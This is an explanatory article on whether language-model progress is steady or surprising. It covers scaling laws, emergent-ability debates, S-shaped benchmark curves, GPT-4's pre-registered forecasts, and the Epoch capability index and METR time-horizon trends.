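# Is the progress of language models a steady trend or a series of surprises, and can their limits be forecast?

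## Steady trends, surprises and limits in language models

Language models are computer programs that produce text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and the assistants that many programmers now use to write code. Some measures of their progress improve so regularly that companies plan investments of hundreds of millions of dollars around them, yet some abilities have appeared years before experts expected them, and others have come late. This record matters for predicting which of the models' present failures will fade as developers do more of what they already do, and which will last until somebody invents something new.

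### How developers build and measure a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, by having it predict each next piece of text from the pieces before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the average error, called the *training loss*. Any skill the model has in grammar or arithmetic comes from this process rather than from rules written by developers.

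*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that compute in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. A leading run now costs roughly $500 million in computing resources alone.

Developers then refine the network, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, and a reward or a penalty adjusts its connections. *Reasoning models* come from heavy use of this technique, often on problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer can check. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, trying possibilities and dropping some, whereas earlier models started on their final answer at once. The report gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning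 that is ground and then drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and explained at length why white sugar counts as dark. A reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before answering coffee. The extra steps require more compute every time somebody uses the model, so developers can now put more compute into running a model as well as into training it.

Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Arguments about progress often cite two of them, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, and random guessing scores about 25%. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the model has to supply the answer itself.

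### Jumps and surprises

People who call progress "sudden" may mean that it was a *discontinuity*, in which a measured quantity jumped well above its past trend, or a *surprise*, a result far from what forecasters had stated in advance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. By that measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. A discontinuity can occur without a surprise, and the reverse, because only a surprise depends on what people believed.

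Training loss usually falls along a smooth curve as language models grow, and developers use that curve to estimate the next model's loss before they train it.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters (people with a record of out-predicting experts) estimated what the best score on the MATH benchmark would be in June 2022. They predicted about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual best score was 50%. According to *Language models surprised us*, an essay first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nearly all of that gain came from one paper, which appeared a day before the deadline. The best published score until then had been about 7%.

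A steady trend can surprise people too. The same essay describes a forecasting tournament of late 2022 in which both experts and superforecasters expected the costliest training run of 2030 to come in at around $100 million to $180 million. Developers passed that sum years early, and nothing had to jump for the forecasts to fail; training runs just went on growing. (The essay's own guess, a run of more than $1 billion by 2025, looks too high against the $500 million in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.)

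The remaining case is a jump that somebody predicted. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted several in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They took tasks such as unscrambling words, on which weaker models score near chance and stronger ones do well. Using only the weaker models, they fitted a curve linking scores on each task to results on ordinary benchmarks, and the curve predicted where scores would rise. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, finding that the predictions were good on the tasks they had chosen.

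Their method worked because they tracked a different quantity from the one that jumped. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives an older example: the first intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Rocket speeds had been climbing faster than aircraft speeds, so Grace argues that anyone following rockets could have foreseen the jump in ocean-crossing speed. Some jumps are even easier to predict. The forum essay *continuous takeoff is a bad name* gives the example of the rounding function, which changes only in jumps but which anyone can extend after seeing a few of them.

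### Predictable on the whole, unpredictable in detail

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known description of this mixture. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, described a "paradoxical combination" in which a large model's loss on a broad range of text is predictable but its specific abilities are not. They used the term general performance to cover both the smooth fall in loss with scale and the tendency of models with lower loss to do better, on average, across many tasks. Neither pattern implies smooth progress on any given task.

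Their clearest example is the addition of three-digit numbers by versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got under 1% of sums right. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version got 80%. On MMLU, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, barely better than guessing, while the full 280-billion version scored 60%. Among a set of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that worked changed very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size next doubled.

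Progress can be steady overall and still surprising on particular tasks. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where tomorrow's temperature is harder to predict than the average for the season. Any one task is a small part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance barely changes. They also give a reason for surprise that doesn't involve sudden jumps. A model accepts any input, so its developers may not know that it has an ability until a user asks for it. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject.

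The examples of abruptness are weaker than they first look, because the tested models differ so much in size. GPT-3's last step in the addition test is a thirteenfold increase in size with no result in between, so a gradual rise across that gap would produce the same two points as a sudden one. Ruan and colleagues argue more generally that a smooth but steep curve looks like a break when five models are spread over many orders of magnitude. Using 77 models, they found smooth curves.

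The broader claim has held up better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a 2024 study by Owen in which forecasts of overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were accurate to within 20 percentage points, while performance on individual tasks was often unpredictable. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) interprets Owen's results the same way. An error of up to 20 points is still large, and developers forecast training loss much more precisely.

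### Why benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve

Progress looks sudden partly because of how tests work. A moderate improvement in a model barely changes its score on a benchmark that is far too hard, where the score stays near zero, or far too easy, where it stays near 100%. The score rises visibly only when the benchmark's difficulty falls between these extremes, so a plot of scores against ability is S-shaped.

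Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as an equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope α is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, so that the score rises over a narrow range of capability, and gentle if they range from trivial to very hard.

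Suppose capability rises by the same amount every year, increasing α(C − D) by one unit. Scores on a benchmark that begins four units too hard will be roughly 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% in successive years. An observer in the second year might report that the models are making no progress, and three years later would report a leap, even though capability rose at the same rate throughout.

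Solving the equation for the underlying improvement gives the real size of any step as the change in ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. A rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, and a rise from 10% to 20% is only slightly larger, at 0.81, though it covers ten points instead of two. A rise from 40% to 60% is also 0.81. The curve flattens again near the top, so going from 96% to 98% takes as much improvement as going from 2% to 4%. GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on addition looks less abrupt on this scale. It is 3.8 units over nearly four doublings in model size, or about one unit per doubling.

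*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) connects the same pattern to spending on compute. Benchmark scores follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but the underlying capability may well follow a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute would yield roughly the same improvement.

All this assumes that capability is a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue, and that scores follow an S-curve, which they adopt as a convenient approximation. Guessing raises the minimum expected score on a multiple-choice test, and faulty questions lower the maximum. On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is two more right answers, which could be luck. Forecasts are also least reliable at the bottom of the curve, because low scores give little indication of how far away the steep part is. Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their method overestimate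 the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A tiny rise at the bottom may reflect a large improvement in capability, but it takes more than one such rise to establish that.

### Two positions on present failures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to late 2025, lists what leading models still did badly. They stated invented facts with confidence (*hallucination*), miscounted objects in pictures, failed to recover from small errors in long tasks, and did worse in languages with little text online.

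One view is that such failures will shrink as developers scale up and refine existing methods. The loss keeps falling, broad scores keep rising, and a weakness that looks permanent today may be one where progress is still on the flat early part of an S-curve. The other view is that some of these failures come from the way language models work, and that removing them will take breakthroughs. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum essay, takes a strong form of the second view. It names six unsolved problems, including reliability, continual learning and generalisation, and asserts that language models have made no progress on any of them. That is hard to accept for reliability, because by 2025 the length of software tasks that AI systems could finish 80% of the time had been doubling about every seven months for six years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

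*A Bear Case* makes a more careful sceptical argument. It accepts that scaling laws, the formulas that predict training loss, are sound, but objects that they predict perplexity (training loss in another form) rather than usefulness in the world. GPT-4.5 lends this objection some support, because OpenAI withdrew the model even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. The essay also predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so the second gain was slightly larger. The essay had allowed in advance for "meaningless benchmark jumps", so this result does not necessarily refute its prediction. But a prediction that no benchmark can count against has to be tested in some other way, such as on real work.

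### What counts as a breakthrough

GPT-5 is a difficult case for both camps, because OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. The gain came from better methods rather than sheer size, and whether those methods amount to a breakthrough depends partly on how the word is defined.

Whether training for reasoning counts as a breakthrough depends on what the word means. Someone who reserves it for a replacement of the whole approach will call this training a refinement, since the network is of the same kind and reinforcement learning is decades old. Someone who applies it to any new method that does what more compute alone had not done will count this training, along with several other methods from the past ten years, including the transformer (the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models) and training on human ratings of answers. Some gains came without any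 retraining. Scores on adding large numbers, for example, jumped once users told models to work step by step. The two people could agree about all of these events and still disagree on whether existing methods had been enough.

Researchers also tend to scale up new methods once they have them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of problems a model solves during reinforcement learning follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, regular enough to extrapolate after the earliest stage of training. The fitted curve includes a ceiling, the level at which further compute stops helping. This suggests that more compute should further reduce a failure that is still shrinking well below the current method's ceiling, while a failure that persists at the ceiling requires a change of method.

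Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that forecasters can largely ignore whether progress comes from scaling existing methods or inventing new ones. When an old method stopped improving with scale, a new one let scaling continue, and the essay predicts that AI companies will do this again with ideas they already have. Extrapolation could then work even if breakthroughs are necessary, because past trends already include the effect of past inventions. However, this depends on a continued supply of workable ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes historical parallels in which DNA sequencing sped up as new techniques arrived, while passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Even an unbroken trend in overall capability would not let forecasters predict when a particular failure will end, since average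 performance can improve for years while one kind of error remains just as common.

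## What smaller training runs predict about larger ones

Developers estimate a large model's loss by first training a series of much smaller models. These runs provide the most controlled evidence on whether anyone can predict progress, because a developer can keep the data and method fixed and change only the scale.

### The scaling law, with a worked example

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model predicts one at a time). They fitted the final loss of all these runs with one formula:

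L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. (α and D meant other things in the equation for benchmark scores.) E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Both are close to 0.35, so doubling N or D reduces the corresponding term by a little over a fifth.

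The coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs by reading the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and then fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding had also done damage. The paper gave β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which for a typical dataset changes the data penalty by about 13%. With the corrected coefficients the formula is:

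L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that run, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752, for a predicted loss of 1.974. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Ten times the compute, divided evenly, multiplies both N and D by the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.0546 and 0.0493, and the predicted loss falls to 1.921.

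The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Ten times the compute lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.921, which raises the typical probability from 13.9% to 14.6%. Even unlimited compute would raise it only to 16.2%. The tenfold increase therefore removes about a third of the loss that training can remove, and a further tenfold increase would remove about a third of what was left.

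Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in ability. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using about as much compute as Chinchilla. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher than Gopher. DeepMind could not have used the formula to predict whether the gap would be one point, seven or twenty.

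### Where extrapolating the loss goes wrong

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, partly because of an earlier scaling law. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Developers who followed the older advice trained very large models on relatively little text. Gopher had about one training token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

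*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to two features of the older study. It used small models and did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers the network can process. These make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so leaving them out distorted the trend. Simulating the Chinchilla study under the same two conditions gave roughly the older, mistaken result. The 2020 loss curves were smooth but still led to the wrong conclusion about how to allocate compute.

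Small runs are also harder to tune than they look. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of only 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network's connections. They could see no law with 4 or 16 combinations and only a rough one with 64, and it became accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An irregular trend among small models may therefore come from inadequate tuning rather than from scale.

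Fitted curves become less reliable when extended far beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues made several independent fits, each from 128 runs, and found that fits which agreed closely near the data diverged at larger scales. This was mainly because they implied very different values of E, the level at which loss would finally stop falling. Besiroglu and colleagues put a standard error of 0.03 on their estimate of E, which is more than half the reduction in loss that ten times the compute would bring in the Chinchilla example. Errors in the separate terms partly cancel out close to the original runs, so the next model's loss is much easier to forecast than E.

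This can affect which design to choose. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network within a steady range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on one version, and small runs pointed to the same one. When the curves were extended to very large models, that version stayed ahead if both were assumed to have the same E, but if each had its own E, the other would eventually overtake it, at sizes the study did not test.

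### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast across a much larger gap in compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was highly accurate. The formula was L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data so that memorised text could not lower the measured loss.

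OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to useful work. HumanEval is a benchmark of programming problems, scored by whether the model's code works. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. Using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a simple curve:

−average(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

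Taking the logarithm of the pass rate shows improvement at the flat bottom of the S-curve, long before the model becomes good at the task. Measuring such low pass rates takes many attempts at each problem, so OpenAI limited the method to problems that every model in the series had solved at least once.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. The report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

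This is strong evidence that some abilities are predictable, because OpenAI made its forecast in advance and extrapolated over such a large distance. But the test was favourable to forecasting, since the method works on problems that weak models occasionally solve, and a forecaster worried about new abilities cares most about problems they never solve. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data. The report also contains no comparable forecast for hallucination, which OpenAI listed among GPT-4's remaining weaknesses, or for the simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth.

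OpenAI gave GPT-4's performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and its outcome and has to decide whether taking the bet was a good idea. The right answer depends on the odds, not on whether the bet won. Scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did far better than earlier models.

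### Emergent abilities

By then researchers had been arguing for some months about whether sudden gains were normal. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice they meant a score that stays near chance as models grow and then, beyond some size, rises well above it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the scores of smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, counts 137 examples in their appendix. Some of the clearest are these:

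| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

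Wei and colleagues allowed that these threshold sizes could change with better data or training, and some already had. On a large part of MMLU, Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do better than guessing, while Chinchilla did so with 70 billion.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The usual scoring for addition, for example, gives credit only if every digit is right, so a model that gets four digits out of five scores the same as one that produces nonsense. When Schaeffer and his colleagues counted correct digits instead, larger models improved gradually and predictably (Quanta Magazine, 2024). The researchers also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One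 requires the exact answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first.

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10. Its success rate is about 0.1% at 50% accuracy per step, 3% at 70%, 11% at 80%, 35% at 90% and 90% at 99%. Steady improvement on single steps therefore looks like a jump in completed tasks. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, and so will a much worse model.

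Wei and colleagues had already warned in their paper that requiring an exact match could make gradual improvement look like emergence. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answer, and it fell even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they thought the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because many of their examples were classification tasks, in which the model chooses from a few labels and there is no long answer to get partly right. The loss also did not let them predict the scale at which the score would start to rise.

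### Whether a gentler score settles the matter

One objection to Schaeffer and colleagues is that users care about the harsh score. An accountant has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five, and a program that is nearly right may not run. Going from 11% to 90% on a ten-step task changes what people can do with the model, even if nothing inside it changed suddenly. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

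The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The harsh score is the right one for judging whether a useful ability can arrive quickly, and it can. The gentler score is useful for predicting that arrival because it starts to rise early. A forecaster who had watched accuracy per step go from 70% to 80% could have worked out that fully correct answers would soon become common, even if the harsh score had been zero the whole time.

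That forecast would still be rough for long tasks, even if the forecast of accuracy per step were excellent, because small errors compound over many steps. Suppose the forecaster expects 99% accuracy per step and the model reaches 97%. The success rate is then 74% instead of 90% on ten steps, and 5% instead of 37% on a hundred. Real steps are also not independent. A model may notice a mistake and correct it, or one mistake may ruin everything after it, so the true success rate can be higher or lower than the simple formula gives.

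Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, points out that after a jump has happened, someone can always find a measure that makes it look smooth, whereas a forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand. The original tests used accuracy because it was the natural thing to measure, not to produce jumps. His complaint is fair for some of the replacement scores. It applies less to giving credit for correct digits, since many teachers already grade that way. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's predictions for HumanEval or the formulas published by Ruan and colleagues, because both teams chose their measure before seeing the results.

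Gwern also suspects that the smooth loss curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each with its own plateau and sudden rise. If ten times the compute added 500 small skills, and each appeared all at once and lowered the average loss by 0.0001, the loss would fall by 0.05, about as much as in the Chinchilla example. The curve would still look smooth, but no one could tell from it whether the next skill would be a better grasp of commas or the ability to break into computers.

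The six tasks of Wei and colleagues offer a partial test. If each task depended on one skill that appeared all at once, the loss on its correct answers should have stayed flat and then dropped. Instead, it fell gradually while the scores were still at chance. This is evidence against a single jump in these tasks, although a task like unscrambling words could draw on several skills that appear at different times. Gwern's point about prediction holds either way.

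### From loss to scores on particular tasks

Since 2023 researchers have mostly tried to find out how often they can predict a score, rather than argue about terminology. Lourie and colleagues report that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably in an earlier study of theirs, from 2025. On the others, scores jumped, fell as models grew, or fell and then recovered. Better scoring rules removed only some of the irregularity. OpenAI's success at predicting HumanEval scores is therefore a poor guide to tasks in general, especially because OpenAI had left out the problems that were hardest to measure.

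Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. If the three wrong options split the rest evenly, at about 23% each, the model gets the question right. If one wrong option has 40%, the model gets it wrong, even though the loss on the right answer is the same. To predict the score, a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change with scale, which the ordinary scaling law doesn't describe.

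Another approach predicts when an ability should appear from a model's loss rather than its size or compute. Du and colleagues (2024) linked emergent abilities to thresholds in the loss. This would help explain why Chinchilla, which had a lower loss, could match or beat a model four times larger. But it doesn't solve the problem of forecasting from models that haven't reached the threshold. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability Salience Vector* that small models' scores on such tasks are difficult to measure when their loss is high, so there is little to fit a curve to.

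Ge and colleagues also showed that the mix of training text can disrupt the relationship. They trained two series of models with the same basic design and text sources, changing only the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on benchmarks of common sense and reasoning. Publicly available models with the same average loss also scored differently on MMLU and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. This is to be expected, because the average counts every token equally, including words like "the" that have little to do with solving an algebra problem.

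To fix this, they weighted each token by how informative it was about the ability in question. They learned the weights from smaller models and used them to predict the scores of larger ones, covering more than 50 public models and six benchmarks. The mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points. However, the weights came from models that already had scores on those benchmarks, so the method extends a known relationship and can't predict an ability that no model has yet shown.

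Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even when they differ in size, settings and design. This holds only while the training data stay the same, so it doesn't conflict with the result from Ge and colleagues, who changed the data. Lourie and colleagues accept this limit and recommend small runs for comparing designs on fixed data, where a lower loss can stand in for greater ability, but not for choosing data. Developers of leading models change their data from one generation to the next, so the finding from Mayilvahanan and colleagues applies to only part of real progress.

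In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss on general text with measurements taken while a model processes an expert's worked solution instead of solving the problem itself. At each token, they checked how highly the model ranked the expert's next token, how uncertain it was, and how confident it was when its prediction differed from the expert's token. The idea is that a model may be unable to solve a whole problem but still recognise most of the right steps. Ten such measurements, each averaged in eight ways, gave 80 candidate predictors.

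They used these predictors to rank 18 reasoning models, from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They chose the combination of predictors using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. They scored each ranking with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The best combination averaged 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single predictor, chosen in the same way, and 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text.

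These results suggest that much of the apparent unpredictability comes from crude measurement. In a further test, Patel and colleagues extrapolated scores over an 18-fold increase in compute during training, with about half the error of existing methods. That increase is much smaller than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast. The main experiment was also about ranking existing models, which is easier than predicting how well a future model will do. The method also needs good worked solutions, so it is of little use for problems that no human or machine can solve.

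In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can perform with a given amount of training compute. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. Most were refined versions of a smaller number of base models, and many performed poorly, so the average score was a weak guide to what was possible. They instead estimated the score that 98% of models trained with a given amount of compute would not exceed. This score followed an S-curve as compute increased. At 10^24 operations, it was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

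They then fitted boundaries to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, covering general reasoning, science, professional knowledge and multi-step stories, the share of new models below the old boundary was within two percentage points of what was expected. On MATH, more new models than expected exceeded the old boundary, and the boundary kept rising.

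The stability is real but modest. Most of the periods were only three months long, and the check covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so it did not test a forecast for a larger model. A crude alternative, one flat line per benchmark regardless of compute, had an average calibration error of 3.6%, against 2.2% for the S-curve. The difference between mathematics and the other benchmarks is more informative. On the test of professional knowledge, base models already came close to the boundary. In mathematics they fell well short of it, so the best scores depended more on how developers refined a model after its initial training. Methods of refinement were changing, and the old boundary could not include the new ones.

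### New methods and larger scale

Results from small training runs can suggest that a task needs a new method when a larger model would be enough. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 performed no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its training to predict the next token might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads in both directions. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and training objective as GPT-3. PaLM used about eight times as much training compute.

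Smaller training runs can also make a good method look useless. Telling a model to work step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, beat ordinary prompting only at about 100 billion parameters. Training on tasks phrased as instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. A developer who had tried either technique only on small models would probably have dropped it. Researchers soon got instruction training to work in smaller models of a different design, so these thresholds depended on how the models were built, not on size alone.

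Small training runs can't test methods that nobody has invented. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss because its small models used the same methods as the large one, and the coefficients in a scaling law describe only the methods that produced the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute by dividing it differently between model size and training data. E limits how well a model can predict ordinary text, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and a formula for text prediction can't be used to predict how much reinforcement learning can improve those answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training or design could raise their boundaries without more compute. Their method would detect this only afterwards, when more than 2% of the newer models scored above the boundary.

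## Trends measured across released models

Developers of leading models mostly do not publish their training losses, so outsiders have to measure progress by what released models can do. Two organisations have done this long enough to draw a trend. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score fitted from its results on many benchmarks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

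### How Epoch puts models on one scale

The ECI uses the equation of Ho and colleagues, in which a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that most closely reproduce the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1, and model A scores 73% on benchmark X and 27% on benchmark Y. Model A is one unit above X and one unit below Y, so Y is two units harder than X. A newer model B takes only Y and scores 50%, which puts it level with Y. An old model C takes only X and scores 12%, which puts it two units below X. Model B is therefore four units more capable than model C, although they have never taken the same test. Links like this let Epoch compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even though the tests that challenged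 the first are far too easy for the second.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a mathematics index built in much the same way and scaled to match the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, so a score of 160 doesn't mean that a model is 7% better than GPT-5 at anything.

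### How METR measures the length of a task

METR hired programmers and timed them on tasks of widely varying length. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the easiest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, while repairing the control program of a four-wheeled robot that slips takes about 30 hours. No existing benchmark covered this range, so METR combined several. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes one set of 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, and another of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

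The model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-curve to its successes and failures:

success rate = σ(s × ln(h/t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as Epoch's, but Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR times people on the tasks and uses the logarithm of that time.

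Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the curve relating success rate to task length, which implies that the model would finish about 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. It would fail about half of five-hour tasks, and an employer who needs an 80% success rate would have to limit it to tasks of under half an hour.

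The choice of success rate also affects whether progress looks sudden. Opus 4.5 set a record when the success rate was set at 50%, but it was about level with older models at 80%.

### Both series to the latest values

The table combines Epoch's published scores with the time horizons Lee lists. The value for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that followed Opus 4.6, comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

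| Model | Date | ECI score | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
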